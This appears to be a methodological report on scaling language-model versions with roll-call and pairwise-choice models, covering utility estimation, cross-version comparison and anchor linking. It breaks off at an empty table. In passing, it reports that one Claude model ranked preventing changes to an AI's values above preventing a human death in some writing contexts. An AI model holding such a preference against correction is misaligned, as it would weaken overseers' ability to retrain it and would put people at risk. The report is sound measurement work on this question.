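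Researchers disagree about which curve describes legislators better. Clinton and Jackman doubted that roll calls alone could settle the question. Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), a group that includes Poole and Rosenthal, later fitted a model that allowed any mixture of the two curves and found that legislators' utility was very nearly bell-shaped across many sets of roll calls. With plenty of data, the choice makes little difference for most purposes. When Clinton and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the 106th House, the two sets of positions correlated at 0.996 and differed mainly among the most liberal Democrats.

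### Bayesian estimation

Clinton and colleagues start with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing the analyst's assumptions about the positions and items before seeing any votes. Combining it with the likelihood gives the *posterior*, which describes what to believe after seeing the votes. They deliberately use vague priors and favor this approach mainly for its computational advantages.

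A program approximates the posterior by simulation. It begins with rough guesses for the items and positions, then draws a plausible difference in utility for every vote, positive for a Yea and negative for a Nay. Given those differences, estimating the items from known positions is an ordinary regression, as is estimating the positions from known items. The program therefore runs the two regressions in turn, drawing at random from the range of plausible answers to each, then draws new utility differences and repeats. After many thousands of rounds, the stored draws approximate the posterior.

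Each draw is a complete set of positions, so the analyst can answer almost any question about them by counting draws. In the 106th Senate, Susan Collins was the 50th senator from the left in 98 percent of draws. The 33rd senator, whose vote matters for overriding a veto, could have been any of 22 people, even though the position of whoever held that rank was known quite precisely. If two versions of a language model are on the same scale, the share of draws in which the new version lies to the right of its predecessor estimates the probability that it does.

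Early versions of NOMINATE probably understated the uncertainty of each legislator's position because they calculated it as if the items were known exactly. Lewis and Poole addressed this in 2004 with a parametric bootstrap, which generates artificial votes from the fitted model, re-estimates the positions from them and measures how much the estimates vary.

In the Bayesian approach, the prior can affect the estimate when an actor has cast few votes or extreme ones. *National Journal*, a political magazine, named Barack Obama the most liberal senator of 2007 based on 99 votes, a third of which he had missed. Clinton and Jackman re-analysed those votes under four priors for the items, from fairly tight to very loose. Obama's estimated position moved from −1.37 to −1.84, on a scale where senators have a standard deviation of 1, and the probability that he was the most liberal senator rose from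 0.11 to 0.23. Under every prior, Bernie Sanders was more likely than Obama to be the most liberal. John McCain had missed more votes than Obama, but he was less extreme and his rank hardly changed.

### Optimal classification

Poole (2000) introduced *optimal classification*, a method that doesn't use probabilities. It searches for the arrangement of actors and cutpoints that puts the most votes on the correct side. It finds the best cutpoint for each item given an order of the actors, and moves each actor to the position where the fewest of its votes are errors given the cutpoints. The method drops the assumptions about the shape of the noise and the exact shape of the utility curve. According to the University of Georgia lecture slides *Optimal Classification*, it still assumes that each actor has a single most-preferred point and that its preference for outcomes declines equally on both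 sides of that point.

For the five answers in the earlier example, an actor between −0.5 and 0 should say yes, yes, no, no, no, which leaves one error. An actor between 0.5 and 1 should say yes, yes, yes, yes, no, which also leaves one. Anywhere between 0 and 0.5 there are two errors. Optimal classification would therefore place the actor in either of the two outer intervals, with no way to choose between them. The logistic model places it at 0.3, in the interval with the most errors of the three, because both errors there are near misses, which the model penalizes only slightly.

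Optimal classification fits every point within an interval equally well, so in one dimension it can give only the order of the actors and the cutpoints. NOMINATE and the Bayesian model get distances between actors from the assumed shape of the curve, which converts rates of inconsistent answers into lengths. This assumption matters less with hundreds of varied votes. Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works* reports that optimal classification then recovers virtually the same coordinates as the parametric methods. An analyst with a small table of model versions can run both kinds of method, and should be wary of any conclusion that depends on distance if they agree only on the order.

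### Items and actors without a finite estimate

If every actor gives the same answer to an item, the cutpoint could be anywhere beyond the last actor. The likelihood keeps rising as the cutpoint moves further away, and the item gives no information about how the actors differ. All the programs drop such items. NOMINATE by default also drops any roll call with less than 2.5 percent of votes on the losing side. It therefore used only 871 of the 106th House's roll calls, while Clinton and colleagues kept 1,073. The extra lopsided votes helped them tell extreme Democrats apart.

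An actor who always chooses the same side of the scale causes the mirror image of this problem. Suppose an actor says yes to all five items in the earlier example. The likelihood is 0.30 at position 1, 0.82 at 2 and 0.996 at 4, and it keeps rising towards 1, so the best estimate is infinity. Producing a finite estimate requires a further assumption, such as a prior. With a normal prior, the most probable position is about 1.3 if the standard deviation is 1 and about 2.7 if it is 5. The estimate depends on the prior because the answers show only that the actor lies to the right of most of the cutpoints.

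NOMINATE confines everyone to the interval from −1 to 1, which stops any actor's estimate from growing without limit. On the 99 votes from 2007, it placed 15 senators, including Obama and Sanders, at exactly −1 or 1. Senator Debbie Stabenow's estimate was −0.91 with a standard error of 1.01, which is hard to interpret on a scale only two units long. Better priors do not make up for the lack of information. An auditor whose items all lie to one side of a model needs new items with more extreme cutpoints, because otherwise a later version could move a long way without changing any answer.

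### Actors that the model does not describe

The program estimates a position even for actors that have none. Like a position-locked model, an actor that answers every item by tossing a coin gets an estimate near the middle of the cutpoints, where the choice model predicts about as many yeses as noes. On the two ten-item lists from the first section, with *β* = 2 throughout, that estimate is about −0.54 in the first session and 0.68 in the second. The coin-tosser therefore appears to have moved more than a full unit to the right, even if both lists are perfectly calibrated on a common scale.

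The reported standard error does not show that the actor has no location on the line. It is about 0.4 with ten items and would be about 0.13 with a hundred similar ones, so adding items makes the estimated location look more precise.

An actor that always says yes can also end up near the middle. If a yes counts as left on half the items and as right on the other half, its answers cancel out and it looks like a moderate. Mixing the directions is still sensible, because the same actor would look like an extremist if every yes counted towards the same side. But the analyst then has to check whether a moderate score reflects moderate views or a bias towards yes.

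A simple check is to measure how well the fitted position predicts the actor's answers, preferably on items left out of the fit. If it predicts them no better than a coin toss, the actor has no position worth reporting. Carroll describes a more formal approach by Lauderdale (2010), which estimates how unpredictable each actor is along with its position.

### Too few actors, and too much alike

Estimating an item's parameters well requires actors near its cutpoint, just as estimating an actor's position well requires items with cutpoints near that position. Suppose an item has a true discrimination of 2 and a cutpoint at 0, and the actors' positions follow a standard normal distribution. Even if the analyst knew every position exactly, the standard error of the estimated discrimination would be about 0.74 with 30 actors, compared with 0.19 with 440, the number of members in the House data.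 Estimates of 0.6 and 3.4 would both be unsurprising with 30 actors. The answers may also happen to switch cleanly from no to yes at some point along the line, in which case the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

Adding items does not solve this, because each one brings two more unknowns and only one answer per actor. A table with 30 actors can therefore never have more than 15 answers per unknown. Carroll notes that Londregan showed in 2000 that standard maximum-likelihood estimates are biased unless there are many choices and many individuals. Clinton and colleagues had to estimate 435 unknowns from 1,907 decisions by nine Supreme Court justices in 213 cases.

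Sampling the same model repeatedly does not create new actors either. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 prompts on economic and social issues and gave them to six models: GPT-3.5, a small Llama model, and a liberal and a conservative version of each that they had fine-tuned. They fitted a two-parameter logistic model to whether each LLM refused to answer, and a related model to which side it took. To satisfy a rule of thumb that the sample should be at least five times the number of items, they collected 105 responses to each prompt from each model and counted all 630 as the sample. The repeats give a good estimate of how often each model refuses, but the curve for each item is still based on only six actors, four of which were fine-tuned to differ politically. An item's estimated discrimination therefore shows how well it separates these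 six models, and may be quite different for another set.

Model versions from one developer are also likely to share quirks. The likelihood assumes that the noise in different actors' answers is unrelated, and shared training data or refusal rules would break that assumption. Parties in Congress cause the same problem. In the 105th Senate, the standard model put every Democrat to the left of every Republican. Clinton and colleagues then added a term for pressure on one party's members in each close vote, and found clear pressure in 93 of 277 close votes. With this change, the most conservative Democrat, John Breaux, had about the same position as the most liberal Republicans. The standard model had counted some of the pressure as differences in position. If ten versions from one developer all avoid a particular phrase, the same error will make that developer's models look further from everyone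 else's than they are.

Clinton and colleagues could separate party pressure from legislators' own preferences only by assuming that parties did not pressure legislators on lopsided votes. An analyst of language models would need a comparable set of items unaffected by developer quirks, and a few dozen versions are too few to identify such items with much confidence.

One solution is to estimate the items' cutpoints and discriminations from a much larger group of actors. Aldahoul and colleagues did this by placing language models among members of Congress, whose votes largely determine those estimates. The models then only have to be placed on an existing scale. However, this works only if each item separates language models the same way it separates legislators, and a bill that divides Congress along party lines may divide language models because of how its summary is worded.

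## Estimating utilities and positions from pairwise comparisons

Placing actors on a scale requires many actors, and a researcher may have only one or two model versions. The researcher can still use pairwise comparisons to estimate a list of utilities for each version, but comparing two lists is harder than producing them.

### Two formulas for a pairwise choice

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a utility *u* and applies the same logistic curve as the model for yes-or-no items:

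P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))).

Suppose a model version chooses more buses over a tax cut in 80 percent of draws. The odds are 4 to 1, so the gap between the two utilities is ln 4, or 1.39. If the version chooses the tax cut over a new stadium in 70 percent of draws, the gap between those utilities is 0.85. The two gaps add up to 2.23, so the formula predicts that the version will choose buses over the stadium in 90 percent of draws. The researcher can check this prediction.

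Thurstone's model supposes that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and that the actor picks whichever option happens to be higher. If the two utilities vary independently, then

P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. With means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations at 1, A wins 76 percent of the time. If B's standard deviation rises to 2, A wins only 67 percent of the time, although neither mean has changed. Comparisons with other options help to tell a variable option from one that is simply closer in value.

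When every option has the same *σ*, the two models give nearly identical curves. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets *σ* to 1 for all 500 concepts in its comparisons. Conventions like this are needed because the choices alone don't determine the unit or the zero, as with actors' positions. In the Bradley–Terry model, Chawla and colleagues fix the zero by making the utilities sum to zero. The unit in this model is the amount of noise in the actor's choices, so a less consistent actor gets utilities that are closer together.

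Random answers can greatly shrink these estimated utility gaps. Chawla and colleagues add a term for the chance that a model picks at random, as some models do when they would rather not choose. If a version picks at random on 20 percent of draws, an option whose utility is 5 higher than its rival's wins 89 percent of the time instead of 99 percent. Without the term, the analyst would estimate the gap at 2.1 instead of 5.

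### Utilities for 23 language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's model to language models on a large scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They generally sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and averaged the results over both orders of the outcomes.

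Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only a subset. They began with a random selection in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a first set of utilities. They then repeatedly asked a batch of new pairs and refitted the utilities, choosing pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted mean utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. Pairs with similar utilities are the most informative, just as items with cutpoints near an actor's position are. For the same number of queries, this method gave more accurate utilities than choosing pairs at random.

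Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, made more decisive choices, and a single list of utilities predicted their held-out choices better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 percent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

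*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) reports a similar result for a later model, GPT-5.1. The model compared all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios ten times each. Of the sampled triples, 99.78 percent contained no cycles, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79 percent of the model's majority choices.

Both results depend partly on the lists of options. Cycles tend to arise among options of similar value, and a list that includes both kayaks and asteroids has many triples with an obvious order. Autenrieth wrote three versions of each scenario: one that follows an educational principle, one that violates it and one that is neutral. Two thirds of his pairs therefore mixed different kinds of scenario, and many of those choices were probably easy. A low rate of cycles rules out random answering but does not show that one ordering explains the close choices. Chawla and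 colleagues reject a single noisy ordering for nearly all the models and datasets they tested.

### Exchange rates and what later studies found

Mazeika and colleagues also estimated exchange rates between goods. They asked about different quantities of each good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted the curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utilities. The exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of quantities with equal utility. On this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

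The curve turns small differences in utility into large exchange rates. If two goods have the same *a*, the rate is e^(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their *b* values. With *a* = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 gives a rate of 10 to 1. If the estimated difference is off by up to 0.3 in either direction, the rate could be anywhere from 5.5 to 18. The direction of a preference is therefore much better supported than the exact exchange rate.

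The lack of a neutral answer may also affect the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used two rating scales to compare the countries from the exchange-rate analysis. A five-point scale with a neutral midpoint gave more uniform scores across countries, while a four-point scale without one produced a hierarchy like that of Mazeika and colleagues. The hierarchy may consist of preferences so slight that the models express them only when they can't give a neutral answer. But a model can also use a neutral answer to avoid a sensitive question, so the uniform scores do not prove that it values all the lives equally.

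Mazeika and colleagues found that their utilities stayed highly correlated when they translated the questions, added typing errors, changed the option labels or placed unrelated software logs before the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead, asking five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no stated task. The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96, yet 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, mostly within subjects such as human life and animal welfare. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in that region when writing the school essay, but it did so for no region when writing the news article or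 Reddit post, or when given no task.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that, for the median pair of outcomes, the exchange rate is 2.47 times as large in the highest of five contexts as in the lowest. Sampling noise alone would put this factor above 1, and the typical shift between two contexts is a factor of 1.55. Their exchange rate is a ratio of two utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' is a ratio of two quantities, so the factor of 2.47 is not a direct measure of how far the ten-to-one figure would move. The changes in rank are still reason enough to report the context along with any utility.

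When a model gives the same letter in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues count the pair as a tie, which they interpret as indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Counting such pairs as ties also improved predictions of held-out choices. These results are good evidence that the model's preference within such a pair is weak compared with its order bias, but they don't show that it has no preference. GPT-4o might value the car at $2,000 or at $5,000 and give the same answers. Where the order bias is strong, as it was for Claude Opus 4.8 through the subscription client, the ties could hide substantial preferences.

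### Why the utilities of two versions cannot be subtracted

Suppose a researcher fits Bradley–Terry utilities to a city-budget questionnaire for an old version and for two possible successors. Each list sums to zero.

| Option | Old version | Successor 1 | Successor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Parks | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Roads | −0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| Stadium | −2 | −1 | −3 |

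The gaps between Successor 1's utilities are all exactly half as large as before, which is what would happen if its choices had simply become noisier. Subtracting the first column from the second makes this change in the unit look like a change in preferences, so Successor 1 seems to like buses less and the stadium more.

For Successor 2, only buses have moved relative to the other options. The gaps between parks, roads and the stadium are the same as before. Subtraction still shows a change in all four utilities because the list must sum to zero, so a rise of 4 for buses appears as a rise of 3 for buses and a fall of 1 for each of the others. The same choices would also result if buses had stayed the same and the other three options had each fallen by 4. No number of pairwise choices from these two versions can distinguish these two descriptions.

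Researchers usually respond in one of three ways, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Method | Assumption | Successor 1 | Successor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate the rankings | Only the order matters | No change | No change |
| Standardise each list to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | The average and spread of the utilities are the same in both versions | No change | Buses rise by 0.28 and the stadium by 0.38, while parks and roads fall |
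| Set roads to 0 and parks to 1 | Both versions value roads and parks equally | No change | Buses rise from 2.5 to 6.5 and the stadium stays at −1.5 |

Rank correlation does not depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale, but it cannot detect changes that leave the order intact. It can also stay high when many neighbouring options swap places, as in Trhlik and colleagues' data. Mazeika and colleagues compared models using cosine similarity, which does not depend on the unit but does depend on the zero, and found that more capable models have more similar utilities by this measure. If each model's utilities are centred on their own mean, cosine similarity equals an ordinary correlation. A high value then shows that the models have similar patterns of preference, but not that their preferences are similarly strong.

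For Successor 2, standardising gives the odd result that the stadium rises more than buses. The large increase for buses widens the spread, so dividing by the spread pulls the stadium towards the middle. Standardising also removes any real change in how strongly a version favours some options over others. Trhlik and colleagues rejected standardising because it would give each context its own moving baseline. They instead set the outcome "no change" to zero in every context. This fixes the zero, but the unit still depends on the noise.

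How clear the result is depends on which reference options the researcher chooses. If buses had been one of the two references in the example, the change in their utility would have appeared as a change in the utility of everything else. The references also need to be far apart, as do two actors whose positions are fixed.

If a version is equally likely to choose a new park or $2 million for the city, then its price for the park is $2 million, regardless of the zero and unit of its utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) points out that recovering such trade-offs from binary choices requires varying the price and fitting a choice model. Mazeika and colleagues did this by offering models $1,000 now or various larger and smaller sums later, then fitting a logistic curve to find the sum at which each model was indifferent. Prices are comparable across versions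 only if the versions value money alike, because a successor that values money less will put a higher price on everything.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues propose a different way to fix the zero. They report a point that separates good experiences from bad ones for a model, in a behavioural sense that does not require consciousness. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) explains that this lets them treat utilities as positive or negative. Comparing versions this way would still leave the unit arbitrary, and would assume that the zero point means the same thing in every version.

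A study can also avoid comparing utilities across versions by using each model's own ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which reports a gap between utilities and behaviour, contrasts outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of that ranking.

### From utilities to positions

With several versions, the analyst can estimate positions directly from the pairwise choices, and the separate zeros then drop out. Suppose that version *v* has position *θ_v*, and that its utility for option *j* is

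*u_jv* = *c_j* + *b_jθ_v*.

Here *c_j* is the option's general appeal and *b_j* is how much its appeal grows as a version's position moves up the scale. Subtracting the utility of option *k* gives

*u_jv* − *u_kv* = (*c_j* − *c_k*) + (*b_j* − *b_k*)*θ_v* = (*b_j* − *b_k*)(*θ_v* − *m*), where *m* = (*c_k* − *c_j*)/(*b_j* − *b_k*).

The Bradley–Terry model applies a logistic function to this difference. The result is the same formula as for a yes-or-no item with discrimination *b_j* − *b_k* and cutpoint *m*, where "yes" means choosing *j*. Adding a constant to all of one version's utilities doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the constant cancels in the difference.

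Suppose a tax cut has *c* = 0 and *b* = 1, road repairs have *c* = 1 and *b* = 1, and buses have *c* = 0.6 and *b* = −1.

| Choice | Discrimination | Cutpoint | Probability at *θ* = −0.5 | Probability at *θ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut over buses | 2 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Road repairs over buses | 2 | −0.2 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Road repairs over tax cut | 0 | none | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The last pair gives no information about a version's position, because the utilities of both options increase equally as *θ* rises. The pair would still help rank the options for a single version.

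The model in which actors prefer closer outcomes is a special case. For an option at *p_j*, the squared-distance utility gives *c_j* = −*p_j*² and *b_j* = 2*p_j* after the −*θ_v*² term shared by all options cancels.

This approach has far fewer parameters to estimate than one that treats each pair as an unrelated item. Fifty options make 1,225 pairs, which would need 2,450 item parameters if treated separately, but here they need only 100 because each option keeps the same *c* and *b* in every pair. Different versions can also answer different pairs, provided that shared options connect the sets of pairs and keep the same *c* and *b* across versions.

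The equation does not remove the need for many versions. With only two, it fits any two lists of utilities perfectly, because a straight line passes through any two points. The analyst could place the old version at −1 and the new one at 1 whatever had changed. A third version makes the equation testable, because the second and third versions must then differ from the first in the same pattern across options. The equation also assumes that all versions are equally noisy. Halving all the gaps between utilities, as Successor 1 did, is not generally the same as moving along the line, so the analyst may need a separate noise parameter for each version.

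Mazeika and colleagues used a related method to compare political values. They estimated language models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals, did the same for more than 30 politicians and party averages, and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which the utilities differed. The first direction separated left from right, and most of the language models sat close together. Principal component analysis fits a similar equation, but to utilities that have already been estimated separately, so differences in noise between models can still look like differences in position. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians, which makes them less reliable reference points than the recorded votes that Aldahoul and colleagues used.

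### Scores that always have the same total

In personality and value questionnaires, respondents often choose which of two statements describes them better, and each statement reflects a different trait. The simplest way to score the answers is to give a trait one point whenever the respondent chooses its statement. Every respondent then has the same total, so the scores are *ipsative*, meaning they rank traits only within one respondent.

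Suppose a questionnaire compares honesty with kindness, honesty with ambition, and kindness with ambition, using ten pairs of statements for each comparison. Each statement's utility equals the actor's level of the trait it describes, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Actor | Levels of honesty, kindness and ambition | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 2, 1 | 16.1, 10.0, 3.9 |
| Q | 1, 0, −1 | 16.1, 10.0, 3.9 |
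| R | 3, 2, 3 | 12.3, 5.4, 12.3 |

P is higher than Q on all three traits but gets the same scores, since only the differences between traits affect the choices. R is as honest and as kind as P, yet its scores for both are lower because it is more ambitious. An auditor who compared P with R could wrongly report a decline in honesty. The fixed total also forces the scores to correlate negatively on average. If the scores for five traits have equal variance, their average correlation must be −0.25, however the traits themselves are correlated.

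*Thurstonian item response theory* replaces the counting with a choice model. It sets each statement's utility to *aθ*, where *θ* is the actor's level of the trait and *a* is the statement's discrimination, which is negative if the statement signals a low level. The choice between two statements depends on the difference between their utilities. If *a* is 1 for every statement, P and Q remain indistinguishable. Suppose instead that a pair offers "I keep my promises", with *a* = 1, and "I rarely help anyone", with *a* = −1. The difference is then honesty plus kindness, or 5 for P and 1 for Q, so P chooses the first statement 99 percent of the time and Q 73 percent. Pairs like this reveal an actor's overall level, which ordinary pairs do not measure.

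They are also easy to fake, because anyone can see which answer looks better. Questionnaire designers therefore have to give up some information about overall levels if they want to make flattering answers harder to give.

### A test with known profiles

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested how well such a questionnaire resists faking. The questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits: agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of each statement from 1 to 9, and their ratings of single trait words correlated at 0.95 with human norms. An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs of nearly equally desirable statements on different traits, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The ratings within a pair differed by at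 most 0.18 points.

The researchers also wrote 50 personas with known trait levels and had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as each one. The models rated each of the 60 statements on a seven-point scale, and separately judged the 30 pairs on a seven-point scale from one statement to the other. They did both tasks twice, once with instructions to be honest and once to make the best possible impression.

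With single ratings, the instruction to impress produced a statistically significant shift in the desirable direction for every model on every trait, 45 shifts in all. With the matched pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were statistically significant. The pairs still recovered much of the personas' profiles, with average correlations between estimated and true trait levels of at least 0.50 for most models, though single ratings often did better. Okada and colleagues note that this comparison disadvantages the pairs, which produced 30 answers per persona compared with 60 for the single ratings.

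However, the pairs may appear to resist faking partly because they cannot detect certain changes in a model's traits. In the published list, 12 pairs have one positive and one negative discrimination, but all 12 involve neuroticism, the only trait where a low level is desirable. If that scale ran from neurotic to calm instead, both discriminations in every pair would have the same sign. A model that moved equally towards the desirable end of all five traits would then change its answers only where the two discriminations differed in size. This is how matching prevents exaggeration, but it would also hide a real difference if one model version were more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing, calm and open than another.

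The scores are also comparable across models partly by assumption. For each format, Okada and colleagues pooled about 900 completed questionnaires from all nine models, 50 personas and two instructions into one fit, and assumed that a statement has the same discrimination for all of them. Their choice model also fixes the zero and unit of each trait by assuming an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher comparing a few model versions without personas would have only a few questionnaires, so they would again need to take the discriminations from a larger group.

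## Linking separate sessions through shared anchors

Suppose that an analyst collects one table of answers in March and another in September, and fits a choice model to each. Each fit has its own arbitrary origin and unit. A version at 0.3 on the March scale and its successor at −0.6 on the September scale may therefore hold the same position or very different ones. *Linking* the sessions means finding two numbers, *A* and *B*, that convert positions from the second scale to the first:

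*x*₁ = *A*·*x*₂ + *B*.

*A* converts the unit and *B* converts the origin. The analyst converts cutpoints in the same way and divides discriminations by *A*, as when rescaling a single session. The second session's answers then fit equally well whatever *A* and *B* are, so the analyst has to get the two numbers from *anchors*, which are items or actors that appear in both sessions and that the analyst assumes have not changed. The city-budget example used roads and parks as anchors by setting them to 0 and 1 for both versions.

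Without anchors, an analyst might standardise each session to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and compare the results. Clinton and colleagues did this for the US Senate of 2001–02, where Senator James Jeffords gave the Democrats control partway through the term by leaving the Republican Party. They scaled the votes before and after his departure separately and looked for senators who had moved. Lofland, Rodríguez and Moser (2016), in *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences*, object that standardising does not guarantee a common scale. It assumes that the average senator and the spread of senators stayed the same, which is part of what the analyst wants to find out. Comparing ranks avoids the problem of units, but one senator can rise in rank only if another falls, so a single move also changes the ranks of colleagues who did not move.

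### Three anchors, one of which drifts

Suppose that two sessions share three items. The analyst has fitted each session separately and has the following estimates.

| | Session 1 scale | Session 2 scale | Session 2, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, cutpoint | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Anchor 2, cutpoint | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Anchor 3, cutpoint | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Old version | 0.3 | | |
| New version | | −0.6 | 0.8 |

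Neighbouring anchors are 1 apart in the first session and 0.5 apart in the second, so *A* is 2. The second anchor's estimate of −1 doubles to −2, but the anchor should be at 0, so *B* is also 2. The new version's position is therefore 2 × (−0.6) + 2 = 0.8, which is 0.5 above the old version, although its raw estimate was lower.

Real estimates contain error, so no line will pass exactly through all the anchors. The mean/sigma method, common in educational testing, sets *A* to the ratio of the standard deviations of the anchors' cutpoints in the two sessions, then chooses *B* so that the cutpoints' means match. In this example, it gives the same answer as before.

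Suppose the third anchor has drifted, perhaps because the item has come to mean something different to the newer models, and its cutpoint in session 2 is 0.0 instead of −0.5. On the session 1 scale, that is a move from 1 to 2. The standard deviation of the anchors in session 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.76, so *A* falls to about 1.31 and *B* to about 1.09. The new version's own estimate is still −0.6, but it now converts to about 0.31, so the change in one of the three anchors has removed the shift of 0.5.

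Checking how well each anchor fits the new line would not identify the one that drifted. The converted cutpoints are −0.87, −0.22 and 1.09, compared with −1, 0 and 1 in the first session. The third anchor, which drifted, fits best because it pulled the line towards itself. Detecting the drift takes more careful tests.

The anchors' discriminations provide a second estimate of *A*. If *A* is 2, each anchor's discrimination in session 2 should be twice its value in session 1. Suppose this still holds for all three items, and the analyst uses it to set *A*, then sets *B* by matching only the means of the cutpoints. *B* is then 1.67 and the new version is placed at 0.47, which recovers about a third of the true shift. But discriminations are hard to estimate from a few dozen actors, so in practice this second estimate may be worse than the first.

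### Four ways to use what the sessions share

| Design | What the analyst needs | What the analyst assumes is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared items | Enough actors in each session to estimate the shared items separately | The shared items' cutpoints and discriminations |
| Shared actors | At least two actors, far apart, who answer in both sessions | Those actors' positions |
| Joint estimation | One table of all the answers, connected by shared items or actors | Whatever connects the sessions |
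| Fixed-parameter scoring | Item estimates from an earlier session | The cutpoint and discrimination of every reused item |

The worked example used shared items as anchors, which allows every actor's estimated position to change between sessions. However, each session needs enough actors to estimate the anchors' positions on its own scale, and a session with only one new model version has too few.

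If two sessions share actors, all the items in the second can be new. If two actors are at −0.8 and 0.6 in the first session and at −1.4 and −0.7 in the second, *A* is 1.4/0.7 = 2 and *B* is again 2. Linking the sessions requires two shared actors in one dimension and at least *d* + 1 in *d* dimensions, the same numbers needed to fix the scale of a single session. For language models, the analyst would ask old versions the new questions, which is possible only while someone still serves those versions unchanged.

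Shor, Berry and McCarty (2007), in *A Bridge to Somewhere*, used shared actors to compare state legislatures with Congress. Some state legislators later win seats in the US House and so have voting records in both places. Shor and colleagues regressed these legislators' House scores on their state scores, then used the fitted line to predict a House score for everyone else in the state legislature. They had 14 such legislators for California, nine for Florida and eight each for Pennsylvania and Michigan. None had served in two state legislatures, so the states can be compared with one another only through Congress.

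Regression can underestimate *A* because error in the predictor scores flattens the line. If a fifth of the variance in the bridges' state scores is error, the estimate of *A* will be about 80 percent of its true value, and legislators far from the bridges will end up too close to them. The ratio of standard deviations avoids this bias if both sets of scores are equally unreliable. With only eight bridges, either method gives an imprecise estimate.

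In joint estimation, which Shor and colleagues call pooled scaling, the analyst puts all the sessions in one table and leaves blanks where an actor did not face an item. Each anchor gets a single set of parameters, so the program places all actors on one scale without a separate conversion. This method uses all the data, and its standard errors can include the uncertainty of the link. The main inconvenience is that the analyst must re-estimate everything when adding a session, which can change positions already published for older versions.

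A joint Bayesian fit will produce positions for every actor even if two sessions share no items or actors, so it can also hide the absence of a link. A prior that gives all positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 pulls both sessions towards the same average and spread, which in effect standardises them separately. Before fitting, the analyst should check that a chain of shared items or actors connects every part of the table.

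Fixed-parameter scoring treats the earlier item estimates as known and finds the position that makes a new actor's answers most likely. There is no *A* or *B* to estimate because the cutpoints are already on the first session's scale. The method works for a single new version and doesn't change the other actors' positions, so it is convenient for regular monitoring. In the earlier example of five items with discrimination 2 and cutpoints from −1 to 1, a version that answered yes three times sits at 0.3, and a successor that answers yes four times sits at 0.96. The standard error of the difference is about 0.84, so a real questionnaire would need many more items to establish a shift of that size.

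Treating the item estimates as exact makes the standard errors too small, as it did in early versions of NOMINATE. Any change in how an item works also directly affects the new version's estimated position. With only one new version, the analyst cannot tell whether an item has changed or the version responds differently to that item, and can only notice that the answers as a whole fit badly.

### How error grows along a chain

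Errors in *A* and *B* affect every converted position. Suppose the two sessions already have the same unit, so only *B* is unknown, and it equals the average difference between the anchors' cutpoints. If each cutpoint has a standard error of 0.3 (roughly the value for an item with discrimination 2 and 20 actors), the standard error of *B* with *n* anchors is √(2 × 0.3²/*n*). That is 0.24 with three anchors and 0.12 with twelve.

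An error in *A* shifts estimated positions more the further they are from the anchors. In the worked example, using 1.8 instead of 2 while keeping the middle anchor fixed would have placed the new version at 0.72 instead of 0.80, and a version at 2 on the second scale at 5.4 instead of 6. The anchors should therefore cover the range where the actors are.

Developers release models often, so an analyst may soon have ten sessions. If the third session shares anchors only with the second, converting its positions takes two steps:

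*x*₁ = *A*₁₂(*A*₂₃·*x*₃ + *B*₂₃) + *B*₁₂.

The unit conversions multiply, so three links that each overstate the unit by 10 percent together overstate it by 33 percent. Errors in the origin are additive. The table continues the equal-unit case and assumes that each link uses its own set of anchors.

| Links in the chain | Standard error with 3 anchors per link | Standard error with 12 anchors per link | Effect of anchors drifting by 0.1 per link |
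|---|---|---|---|
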